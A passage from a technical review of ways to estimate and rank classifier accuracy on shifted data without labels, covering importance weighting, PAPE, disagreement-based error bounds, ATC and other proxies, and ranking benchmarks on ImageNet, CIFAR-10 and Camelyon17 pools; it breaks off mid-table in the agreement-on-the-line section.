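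But the assumption doesn't have to determine P_T(Y | X). In the example with the bell curves, the classifiers with thresholds of −1 and 0 disagree on 30% of the target inputs. The threshold of 0 is right on 73% of these under covariate shift and on 91% under label shift, so it is the better classifier in both cases, even though the other classifier's error could be 29.5% or 40.5% depending on the shift. The thresholds of 0 and 0.69 disagree on 13.5% of the inputs. The threshold of 0 is right on 65% of these under covariate shift but only 33% under label shift, so this comparison, unlike the first, requires knowing which shift occurred.

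Choosing by source accuracy also requires an assumption about q. The gap in source accuracy follows the same formula, with d and q measured on source data, so the rule assumes that the model that is right more often when the two disagree on source data is also right more often when they disagree on target data. Two Camelyon17 classifiers with equal source accuracy are each right on half of the source examples where they disagree, so the rule cannot rank them.

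The formula also shows that the labels worth collecting are those for patches on which the models disagree. If q is 0.6, about 100 labeled disputes are enough to put the observed share two standard errors above one half. With a disagreement rate of 6%, a pathologist who chose patches at random would have to label about 1,600 to find that many disputes.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

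If the shift is a covariate shift, labeled source data can settle the ranking. Importance weighting counts each source example in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target data:

acc_T(f) = E_S[w(X) · 1[f(X) = Y]], with w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x).

Suppose 20% of the source patches and 80% of the target hospital's patches are darkly stained, and the hospitals differ in nothing else. Dark patches then get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and light patches a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Model A is right on 98% of light patches and 80% of dark ones, and model B on 92% and 90%. On the source data, A's accuracy is 94.4% and B's is 91.6%. After weighting, A gets 83.6% and B gets 90.4%, which are their true target accuracies.

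Importance weighting uses the same weights for every model, so a source example on which two models agree adds equally to both weighted accuracies. Errors in the weights affect the comparison only through the source examples where the models disagree, which makes ranking two similar models less sensitive to these errors than estimating the accuracy of either.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead, as P_T(y) / P_S(y). In the example with the bell curves, they would be 1.6 for class 0 and 0.4 for class 1. Garg and colleagues describe methods that estimate these weights from unlabeled target inputs, provided that the input distributions of the classes are linearly independent. Weighting by input would rank the threshold of 0 first in the bell curve example, while weighting by class would rank 0.69 first, so someone still has to decide which kind of weight to use.

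Importance weighting also requires the source data to cover the target data. If some kind of input never occurs in the source data, P_S(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. When the two datasets barely overlap, a few source examples get most of the weight and the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. This is a serious problem for the hospital, because raw images from two hospitals may hardly overlap when their staining differs.

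In theory, the hospital could replace each image with a summary that leaves out the stain but keeps everything relevant to the label. This works only if the label depends on the summary in the same way at every hospital, which the hospital can't confirm from unlabeled images. Garg and colleagues tested a very short summary, the model's confidence. On natural shifts of ImageNet, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, apparently because confidence didn't capture enough of what had changed. The entropy version of ATC was off by 0.8 points on average.

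### PAPE

Tables with a modest number of columns suit importance weighting better than images do, because their densities are easier to compare. A current method for such data is Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. Several of them work at NannyML, a company that makes software for monitoring deployed models. PAPE estimates the performance of a two-class model as follows:

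1. Pool the source and target inputs and train a second classifier, h, to tell them apart. Its output h(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the target data.
2. Turn this output into a weight for each source input, w(x) = (n_S / n_T) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where n_S and n_T are the sizes of the two samples. With samples of equal size, an output of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.
3. Using these weights, fit a function c on the labeled source data that converts the model's score into the probability of the positive class.
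4. Apply c to the model's scores on the target data. The estimated accuracy is the average of c over inputs that the model classifies as positive and of 1 − c over the rest.

Ordinary importance weighting counts right and wrong answers on source examples, whereas PAPE averages probabilities over target examples. PAPE is therefore less sensitive to random variation in small samples. It resembles average confidence after calibration, except that it fits the calibration to the target inputs. The model's predictions don't change.

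Białek and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of PAPE's accuracy estimate. The bound depends on the gap between each corrected score and the actual share of positives among target inputs with that score. If these gaps average at most α, the estimate is off by at most α. The order of two models is therefore certain only when their estimates differ by more than the sum of their α values. If each α is one percentage point, the bound doesn't guarantee the order for a gap of 1.2 points like the one between the two tumor classifiers. PAPE could still rank such models correctly, since errors in the shared weights may push both estimates in the same direction. Measuring α directly would require target labels.

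The main experiment used US census data from 50 states and five prediction tasks, such as income and employment. Białek and colleagues trained five types of classifier on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and tested them on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Excluding unsuitable cases left 959 combinations of dataset and model. They divided each estimation error by the standard error from randomly sampling 2,000 people, so that stable and unstable models counted equally.

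On this scale, the average error for accuracy was 0.97 for PAPE, 1.04 for importance weighting, 1.13 for DoC and 1.58 for ATC. Using the 2016 accuracy unchanged gave 1.62. Even with no shift, random variation between batches would leave an error of about 0.8, so PAPE had little room to improve further. Its lead over plain importance weighting is small, and both methods benefit here from the small number of features. The comparison measures how well each method estimates accuracy, not how well it ranks the five classifiers.

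PAPE fails under concept shift, and it can't correct scores for kinds of target inputs that are missing from the source data. Białek and colleagues add that it needs more labeled source data as the number of features grows.

### A bound from disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the covariate-shift assumption with one about how badly the true labels could treat a particular model. For classifiers f and g, let ε_T(f, g) and ε_S(f, g) be their disagreement rates on target and source data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference,

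Δ(f, g) = ε_T(f, g) − ε_S(f, g).

If y* is the rule that gives the true labels, disagreeing with y* is the same as being wrong. The target error of f is therefore its source error plus Δ(f, y*). Nobody can calculate Δ(f, y*) without target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg look for a rule that makes f look at least as bad as the true labels do. They train a critic, a linear classifier that takes the model's features or logits as input, to agree with f on the source data and disagree with it on the target data. The assumption is that the critic g succeeds well enough for Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

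target error of f ≤ source error + Δ(f, g) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where source error and Δ(f, g) are measured on held-out samples.

Suppose f has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source data and 17% of the target data. The first two terms add up to 20%. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the bound is 23.4%.

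The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to contradict f on the target data, while the true labels were not chosen to do so. If this training doesn't produce a simple rule that fits the source data and contradicts f on the target data, then f can do badly only if the true rule is complicated. But apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17. For models trained in ordinary ways, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases when the critic used logits. ATC, which is meant to estimate the error accurately rather than bound it, underestimated it in 70% of cases. But ATC's estimates were closer to the true error, differing from it by 6.7 points on average, compared with 15.0 points for the bound.

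The bound held in only 75% of cases for models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which train a network so that its features can't be used to tell source inputs from target inputs. A critic with a large discrepancy could tell them apart, so the training suppresses such critics whether or not the model is accurate.

### Ordering models by their upper bounds

Upper bounds on error don't necessarily rank models by their true error. If f has a bound of 20% and g a bound of 25%, their true errors could still be 18% and 10%. Sorting by the bound works only if the slack, the distance between bound and true error, is similar for all candidates. The slack may differ because the critic works with each model's own features or logits, and the assumption is made separately for each model. When Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic the full features instead of the logits, the bound's average distance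 from the true error rose from 15 to 28 points. In a mixed pool, domain-adversarial training could lower a model's bound without lowering its error. Rosenfeld and Garg didn't test how well the bound ranks models.

However, an upper bound on one model's error can sometimes prove which of two models is better when it is combined with their disagreement rate, d. Whenever f and g disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their errors add up to at least d. If the bound for f is below d/2, then g's error must be above d/2, and f is better. For two classifiers that disagree on 6% of the patches, the bound would have to be below 3%, but with 10,000 examples of each kind, the sampling term alone is too large for that. Camelyon17 also has pairs with similar source accuracy but target accuracies of about 95% and 50%. Such a pair must disagree on at least 45% of the patches, so any valid bound below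 22.5% for the better model would prove that it is better, even a bound about 15 points above its true error of 5%. The method can therefore identify a very poor model, but it is of little use for choosing between two good ones.

A bound from Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, has an unknown term that is the same for every candidate. It compares a model h with every rule r in a reference class:

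SMAE(h) = maxᵣ [share of target inputs where h and r disagree − source error of r].

Shift multiaccuracy error (SMAE) can be calculated without target labels. It is large if h often disagrees, on the target data, with a rule that was accurate on the source data. Suppose the class contains just two rules, with source errors of 4% and 10%, and h disagrees with them on 9% and 12% of the target inputs. The differences are 5 and 2 points, so SMAE(h) is the larger, 5%.

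Stavropoulos proves that the target error of h is at most SMAE(h) + λ, where λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. The same λ appears in the classical Ben-David bound. It is generally unknown without target labels, but it doesn't depend on h, so the hospital can rank the candidates' bounds by SMAE(h) alone. The gap between the bound and the actual target error can differ between models, so the model with the lowest bound has the best guarantee but may not be the most accurate.

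## Benchmarks of ready-made models: estimating accuracy versus ranking

Most tests of label-free proxies measure how far the estimated accuracy is from the true accuracy, but a small error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose three models have target accuracies of 70, 72 and 74%. A method that estimates 73, 72 and 71% has an average error of only 2 points, yet it ranks the models in reverse order. Another method could estimate 50, 52 and 54% and rank them correctly, despite an average error of 20 points.

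### Shared and individual errors

The estimate for model i can be written as

estimateᵢ = aᵢ + b + uᵢ,

where aᵢ is the model's target accuracy, b is the average error over the whole pool, and uᵢ is the rest of the error for that model. The estimates of 50, 52 and 54% have b = −20 and no individual errors. The estimates of 73, 72 and 71% have b = 0 and individual errors of 3, 0 and −3. Adding the same b to every estimate never changes the order, so only the individual errors can cause ranking mistakes. Mean absolute error counts both.

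How much harm the individual errors do depends on how far apart the models are. If these errors are unrelated to accuracy and have a standard deviation of s, and the accuracies in the pool have a standard deviation of τ, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between estimates and accuracies is

τ / √(τ² + s²).

If an estimator's errors are independent of true accuracy and have a standard deviation (s) of 2 points, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy is 0.98 when the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation (τ) of 10 points, 0.71 when τ is 2 and 0.45 when τ is 1. The same estimator can therefore have a high correlation on a pool that includes very weak models and a much lower one on a shortlist of good models.

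### ATC's error results

Garg and colleagues tested ATC as an accuracy estimator. They kept one trained network fixed, usually a DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 for images, applied it to many shifted test sets, and reported the mean absolute error. On natural shifts of ImageNet, the errors were 0.8 points for the entropy version of ATC, 5.8 for DoC and 6.0 for average confidence. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, they were 2.9 points for ATC, 6.1 for DoC and 6.9 for average confidence.

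ATC's largest errors came on BREEDS, a group of datasets that merge ImageNet classes into broader ones, so the target data can contain subpopulations (kinds of object) that the source data lack. On Living-17, one of these datasets, ATC was off by 4.2 points when the target had the same subpopulations as the source and by 11.4 points when it had new ones. On Nonliving-26, its errors were 10.3 and 18.3 points. DoC's errors on new subpopulations were even larger, at 25.7 points on Living-17 and 29.3 on Nonliving-26.

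These results don't test ranking, because they never compare the order of several models on one target. Even estimates that are off by 0.8 points can rank two models in the wrong order if the errors go in opposite directions and the true accuracies are less than 1.6 points apart.

Later measurements suggest the errors vary considerably between models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, remeasured ATC on many of the same source datasets, using networks saved at different stages of training. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, the maximum-confidence version of ATC was off by 12.0 points, compared with 3.0 in 2022.

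On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two studies even differ on which method is better. Garg and colleagues (2022) found an error of 2.4 points for ATC and 14.8 for average confidence, while the 2026 study found 10.3 for ATC and 2.0 for average confidence. Garg and colleagues used a fully connected network and the 2026 study used a small convolutional one, though the test sets may also have differed. If the choice of network explains much of this reversal, the errors for individual models in a pool of mixed architectures could be large.

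### Twelve scores on large pools

Deng and colleagues tested ranking directly, with twelve scores and three groups of models:

- The ImageNet pool has 180 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 90 vision-language models. The targets include ImageNet-V2, sketches, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), blurred images, and ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because they fool classifiers.
- The CIFAR-10 pool has 65 networks with different architectures. Its targets are CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures, and CIFAR-10 images with strong artificial noise.
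- The WILDS group has the 45 Camelyon17 classifiers, 66 iWildCam models that differ in architecture and learning rate, and a set of public models for DomainNet, which contains pictures in several styles.

For Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the true ranking of the models is based on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare animal in iWildCam counts as much as a common one.

The table gives Spearman coefficients for five of the twelve scores. Deng and colleagues did not include source accuracy, so its column comes from Tu and colleagues' 2024 paper on SoftmaxCorr, which used it as a baseline.

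| Target | Source accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | Class entropy | Nuclear norm | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.709 | 0.994 | 0.483 | 0.939 | 0.921 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.505 | 0.862 | 0.981 | 0.836 | 0.975 | 0.935 |
| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.883 | 0.962 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet-Blur | 0.637 | 0.816 | 0.937 | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.593 | 0.754 | 0.828 | −0.554 | 0.839 | 0.964 |
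| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.828 | 0.950 | 0.610 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.866 | 0.651 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.727 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10 with noise | 0.641 | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.931 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.021 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.630 |
| DomainNet | – | 0.598 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.919 | 0.855 |
| iWildCam | – | 0.912 | 0.835 | −0.415 | 0.876 | 0.619 |

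Deng and colleagues average the coefficients within each of the three groups and then across the groups. The nuclear norm has the highest average, 0.883, ahead of confidence optimal transport (COT) at 0.848 and SoftmaxCorr at 0.845. ATC scores 0.760 and average confidence scores 0.656.

These averages count CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 as two tests, which is doubtful. The two sets contain different images, yet four of the twelve scores have the same coefficient on both to three decimals, and two more differ by at most 0.002. Some of the CIFAR-10.1 entries may therefore be copies, so the table omits CIFAR-10.1. Counting the pair once lowers ATC's overall average to 0.738 and barely changes the nuclear norm's (0.880).

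ATC and the nuclear norm each rank the models better on six of the twelve targets in the table. The nuclear norm has the higher average because its coefficient never drops below 0.727, while ATC's falls to 0.220 on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 0.111 on Camelyon17.

The weighted Kendall coefficient emphasizes the top of the ranking. By this measure, ATC is slightly ahead of the nuclear norm on the ImageNet targets, with an average of 0.916 against 0.901, but far behind on the WILDS group, with 0.391 against 0.747.

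### Adding the missing baseline

Combining columns from two papers is reasonable because their model pools seem to be nearly the same. Tu and colleagues describe 173 ImageNet models and 89 vision-language models, and 65 networks for CIFAR-10. On each of the nine ImageNet and CIFAR-10 targets, SoftmaxCorr has the same coefficient in both papers. On DomainNet, even average confidence has different coefficients in the two papers, so the table omits source accuracy there.

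The nuclear norm's coefficient of 0.885 on CIFAR-10.2 is high, but the added column shows that source accuracy reaches 0.983. Source accuracy also beats the nuclear norm on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-V2, its lead over SoftmaxCorr is larger when measured by the weighted Kendall coefficient, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, than by the Spearman coefficient. The weighted Kendall coefficients are 0.911 for source accuracy and 0.758 for SoftmaxCorr.

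On the other ImageNet targets, all the scores except class entropy rank models better than source accuracy does, often by a wide margin. Much of this advantage may come from mixing two kinds of model. Tu and colleagues show that vision-language models follow different lines from ordinary ImageNet models when target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy. As with pretrained models and models trained from scratch on iWildCam, source accuracy can then misrank models of different kinds even if it ranks the models within each kind perfectly. The results therefore show that proxies are useful for a mixed pool, but a hospital choosing among similarly trained networks might gain less.

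ATC equals source accuracy minus the fall in the share of confident predictions, so comparing the two shows what the fall contributes. On ImageNet-R, subtracting the fall raises the coefficient from 0.452 to 0.950. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it lowers the coefficient from 0.641 to 0.220, so source accuracy alone would have been the better proxy. The coefficient for average confidence is only 0.049 on these images, which suggests that the networks' confidence under heavy noise has little to do with their accuracy.

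Neither source accuracy nor ATC is useful for ranking models on Camelyon17. With 45 models, the Spearman coefficient of a score unrelated to performance has a standard error of about 0.15, so source accuracy's −0.021 and ATC's 0.111 are both consistent with no relation. In the earlier paper, ATC's coefficient was −0.111 instead of 0.111, while average confidence had 0.192 in both. SoftmaxCorr rose from 0.420 to 0.630 between the papers, so small differences between scores on this dataset mean little. But the nuclear norm's 0.772 is well outside the range expected by chance.

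On DomainNet, Tu and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.350 for source accuracy and 0.740 for SoftmaxCorr. The models were trained with nine domain-adaptation algorithms, which use unlabeled target data to improve target accuracy. Source accuracy may not reflect that improvement, so a score computed on the target data has a natural advantage here.

Tu and colleagues also checked how many target images SoftmaxCorr needs. With 1% of the CINIC-10 images, its coefficient fell from 0.821 to 0.596, but with 5% it was 0.838. For choosing among checkpoints from one network's training, they report coefficients above 0.93 on CINIC-10. But accuracy usually rises during training, so ranking the checkpoints by training time alone might do nearly as well.

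### Does the best estimator also rank best?

Deng and colleagues also tested the twelve scores on estimating accuracy, so we can compare the scores' order on that task with their order on ranking models. For each of several fixed models, they used R² to measure how well a score tracked accuracy across many altered test sets.

An R² of 0.98 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.88 are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show which task is harder. The order of the scores within each column is more informative. Several of the printed overall averages don't match the entries they summarize, so the table uses averages recalculated from the individual entries, first within each group of datasets and then across groups.

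| Score | Estimating: average R² | Place | Ranking: average Spearman | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 1 | 0.883 | 1 |
| COT | 0.971 | 2 | 0.848 | 2 |
| Information maximization | 0.944 | 3 | 0.677 | 7 |
| Class transport distance | 0.935 | 4 | 0.772 | 4 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.886 | 5 | 0.845 | 3 |
| MaNo | 0.882 | 6 | 0.667 | 8 |
| ATC | 0.877 | 7 | 0.760 | 5 |
| Average confidence | 0.873 | 8 | 0.656 | 9 |
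| DoC | 0.869 | 9 | 0.746 | 6 |
| Negative entropy | 0.851 | 10 | 0.580 | 10 |
| Class entropy | 0.829 | 11 | 0.529 | 11 |
| Energy | 0.770 | 12 | 0.373 | 12 |

The methods place in a similar order whether they are judged on estimating accuracy or on ranking models, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.87. The nuclear norm and COT lead on both tasks, and energy is last on both. But DoC and ATC place higher on ranking than on estimation, and information maximization places lower.

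DoC rises because it adds a term to average confidence that differs between models. For a single model, source accuracy and average confidence on source data are fixed, so this term is constant and the two scores order the test sets identically. Their R² values differ slightly only because Deng and colleagues apply the probit transform to the axes before fitting the line. Across models, the term carries information about source accuracy and overconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, this raises the coefficient from 0.709 for average confidence to 0.988 for DoC. On Camelyon17, where source accuracy is uninformative, it lowers the coefficient from 0.192 to 0.046.

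Energy fails at ranking because it depends on logits, which can be very different for two models with the same probabilities. Its coefficient on ImageNet-V2 is −0.230. Similarly, Tu and colleagues found no clear relation to accuracy when they computed SoftmaxCorr from logits. They suggest the reason is that different models' logits lie in very different ranges.

Most of information maximization's shortfall comes from targets with uneven classes. Its score falls to −0.190 on iWildCam because it includes class entropy, which ranks the models there in partly reversed order.

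### Balanced and unbalanced targets

The dispersity scores assume balanced classes, and the pattern across targets fits that assumption. On Camelyon17 and the noisy CIFAR-10 images, which have balanced classes, the dispersity and hybrid scores do far better than ATC or average confidence. Class transport distance reaches 0.959 on the noisy images.

On Camelyon17, the nuclear norm must benefit from reflecting how certain the predictions are, as well as how evenly they are split between the two classes. If the models were fully certain about every patch, the nuclear norm, class entropy and class transport distance would all depend only on how close the predictions are to an even split, so they would rank the models identically and have the same coefficient. Their coefficients are 0.772, 0.581 and 0.572.

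A hospital that sees few tumors shouldn't expect a coefficient of 0.772, because its own slides are not balanced. Deng and colleagues tested unequal class sizes by following only one model across datasets, so the evidence on ranking models under class imbalance comes from targets that happen to be unbalanced.

On two such targets, ImageNet-A and iWildCam, class entropy has negative coefficients, while those of the nuclear norm remain high. SoftmaxCorr has the highest coefficient of all twelve scores on ImageNet-A, 0.964, but only 0.619 on iWildCam. This may be because the vision-language model that supplies its expected class shares is much worse at recognizing animals in camera-trap photos than everyday objects. Plain average confidence reaches 0.912 on iWildCam, higher than any of the hybrid scores.

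A medical benchmark shows that class imbalance can lead to a poor choice of model when models are selected by class entropy. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features to sort white blood cells into five types, using images from one laboratory pipeline, and tested it on images from three others.

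Source performance barely distinguished the encoders, which all had a macro-F1 between 0.98 and 0.997 on source data. On the most shifted target, MLL23, its rank correlation with target performance was only 0.27. The best encoder on source data came 10th there, with a macro-F1 of 0.552, while the best encoder on MLL23 reached 0.704, so choosing by source performance gave a regret of 0.152. On another target, the best encoder on source data was also the best on the target, and the regret was zero.

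When each cell type was equally common in the target data, choosing the encoder with the highest class entropy worked almost as well as choosing with labels. In real blood samples, however, one cell type, the neutrophil, usually dominates. When Sharma and Tapadiva resampled the target data to have unequal proportions of cell types, the same rule had a regret of 0.25 to 0.37. For comparison, the best and worst encoders on MLL23 were 0.32 apart. Sharma and Tapadiva found no reliable label-free way to select an encoder.

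### Foundation models as a reference

Several recent methods bring in an outside model to check the candidates' predictions. Usually this is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can handle many tasks. The method of Li, Zhao and colleagues, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), uses one of two vision-language models, CLIP or SigLIP. It estimates a candidate's accuracy in four steps:

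1. Compute the foundation model's similarity between each target image and each class name, and turn the similarities into probabilities. A single temperature for the whole dataset makes these probabilities as close as possible to the candidate's.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the model that is more confident. The result stands in for the unknown label.
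3. Score the image by multiplying the candidate's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adding up the products.
4. Set a threshold on source data so that the share of scores below it equals the candidate's source error. The share of target scores below the same threshold is the estimated target error.

The last step is the same as in ATC, so source accuracy enters this estimate too.

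Across 18 groups of test sets, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT, the thresholded version of COT, and 8.5 for the maximum-confidence version of ATC. FRAP was the best method on 6 of the 18 groups, but its results were uneven. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, it was off by 2.1 points, while the best older method was off by 7.0. But on MNIST it was off by 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence.

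Further tests separate the foundation model's contribution from the procedure's. Treating CLIP's own predictions as the true labels gave an average error of 10.3 points, which is worse than combining CLIP with the procedure. Replacing CLIP with random probabilities gave 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. CLIP's knowledge of images therefore reduces the error by about 1.6 points compared with random probabilities.

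Li, Zhao and colleagues tested different architectures, random seeds and stages of training, which would have allowed a ranking test, but they report only absolute errors. Lower errors may not mean better ranking, because each candidate helps to construct the reference it is scored against, and a more confident candidate has more influence on that reference. Suppose CLIP gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. A candidate that gives cat 0.99 gets a score of 0.76, while one that gives cat 0.70 gets 0.52. If the image shows a dog, both are wrong, but the overconfident candidate gets the higher score. The separate threshold for each candidate corrects for this only to the extent that the candidate is equally overconfident on source and target data.

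Tu and colleagues tested ranking models by how often each one disagreed with a large vision-language model. The rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy was 0.746 on ImageNet-R, 0.021 on ObjectNet and −0.379 on ImageNet-V2. Since the sign changes between datasets, a user without labels wouldn't know whether to prefer models that agree with the reference or models that don't. SoftmaxCorr, which uses the same vision-language model only to estimate the share of each class, had rank correlations above 0.9 on all three.

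Direct comparison rewards similarity to the reference, including shared mistakes. Suppose the reference is right on 80% of the images. A candidate that copies it exactly has perfect agreement and 80% accuracy. A candidate with 90% accuracy can agree with the reference on at most 90% of the images, so it ranks below the copy. The comparison can still identify candidates that are much worse than the reference, but it becomes misleading once the candidates are about as good as the reference.

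Other 2026 papers on accuracy estimation also leave ranking untested. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) start from a company that must choose among newly released models without labeled data. Their system, MetaEvaluator, learns from other models whose accuracy on various shifted datasets is known, then adapts to each new model. Yet they measure its success by mean absolute error. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, who calibrate each class separately, also report their main result as a reduction in estimation error, of 43% on real-world classification tasks.

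For language models, two studies from 2026 report rankings, although only one involves distribution shift. In *CoEval* (2026), a panel of language models judges the candidates' answers. On science and reasoning questions, the panel's average ranking of 13 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with their true accuracy. Giving more weight to questions that separate the models, and to judges that agree with the rest of the panel, raised the correlation to 0.95. Nearly half of the questions then had almost no weight, which is expected because only questions on which models differ can affect their order. The candidates ranged from GPT-4o to a one-billion-parameter Llama, so many pairs were easy to order.

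*NEX* (2026) ranks variants of the same language models, a harder kind of pool, under distribution shift. Its score is based on the activity of the models' neurons. Across 20 combinations of model family and benchmark, the score's Pearson correlation with accuracy averaged 0.778. The variant with the highest score was on average 2.67 percentage points less accurate than the best variant. The score passed a stricter test of identifying the leading variants, based on the top three, in only 7 of the 20 cases.

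## Studies of agreement between models

The agreement rate between two models can't show which one is better, so a ranking requires agreement rates from many pairs. Some researchers use the disagreement between two training runs to estimate their error. Others use agreement across a whole pool of models to find out how target accuracy depends on source accuracy.

### Two runs of the same training procedure

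Two training runs of the same network usually start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so they produce slightly different models. If each model has an error of 20%, their disagreement can range from 0% of inputs, when their mistakes are identical, to 40%, when their mistakes never coincide. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate was close to the error. Among networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement 34.8% when the runs differed in both training images and initial weights. When only the initial weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%.

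This suggests ranking training procedures by training each one twice and preferring the one whose runs disagree least. Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as width, depth and batch size, and Kendall's coefficient between disagreement and error was generally above 0.85. It fell to about 0.6 when the comparison included only networks trained with data augmentation, or only networks trained without it, so part of the high value came from the difference between these two groups. The tests also used data from the training distribution, where labeled validation data would give the ranking directly.

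One experiment on distribution shift used pairs of networks trained on one style of picture in PACS and tested on the others. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement within a pair roughly matched error for all but three of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photos and testing on cartoons, training on photos and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photos.

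### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues trace the match to the calibration of the ensemble of all possible training runs, rather than of a single network. The ensemble has class-wise calibration if, among the inputs for which a share q of the runs predict class k, a share q belong to class k.

With two classes, the proof is short. Consider all inputs for which a share q of the runs predict class 0.

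- Two random runs disagree if one predicts class 0 and the other class 1, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a share q of these inputs belong to class 0, and a random run is wrong on them with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q belong to class 1, and a run is wrong on them with probability q. The expected error is again 2q(1 − q).

Since this holds for every q, it holds for the whole dataset. If q is 0.8, both rates are 32% across the group, but they needn't match on any single input. A run is wrong 20% of the time on the group's class 0 inputs and 80% of the time on its class 1 inputs, which averages to 32%.

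With more than two classes, a weaker calibration condition that pools the classes is enough for expected disagreement to equal expected error. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two is at most the pooled calibration error. The bound is loose. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with different images and initial weights, the calibration error was 0.044 and the gap was 0.012.

Calibration constrains how often two models are wrong on the same inputs. With two classes, the models' average error is half their disagreement rate plus the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Disagreement therefore equals average error only if both are wrong on half as many inputs as they disagree on. If both are wrong more often than that, disagreement understates their average error.

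### Checking calibration takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on the target data requires target labels, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues list this problem among their caveats.

Kirsch and Gal also show that expected disagreement equals 1 − Σₖ pₖ², averaged over the inputs, where pₖ is the share of runs that predict class k. This is the error the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. Disagreement is therefore a kind of confidence score, and overconfidence distorts it as it distorts average confidence.

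They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the CIFAR-10 test set and the shifted CINIC-10. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Yet error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between error and disagreement leveled off. Disagreement may therefore remain informative under shift, but the calibration bound doesn't explain why.

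Disagreement between runs can rank training procedures correctly without being a calibrated estimate of their error. For example, it would still order them correctly if it understated every procedure's error by five points. The ranking goes wrong when one procedure's runs resemble each other more than another's for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Neither paper measures how well disagreement ranks procedures on shifted data.

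### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues don't require disagreement to equal error. They compare agreement on the source data with agreement on the target data, and the two models in a pair can have different architectures. Baek and colleagues estimate target accuracy as follows:

1. For many pairs of models, measure agreement on the source data and on the target data.
2. Apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to both numbers and plot one point per pair.
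3. Fit a straight line through the points, with slope a and intercept b.
4. For each model, compute Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b) as the estimate of its target accuracy.

The last step takes a line fitted to agreement and applies it to accuracy. The justification is empirical. For each of eight shifts, Baek and colleagues fitted one line to the agreement between pairs of models and another to the accuracy of single models. They used 50 pretrained networks for ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 models for each of the other shifts. The table shows six of the eight shifts.

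| Target | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 |
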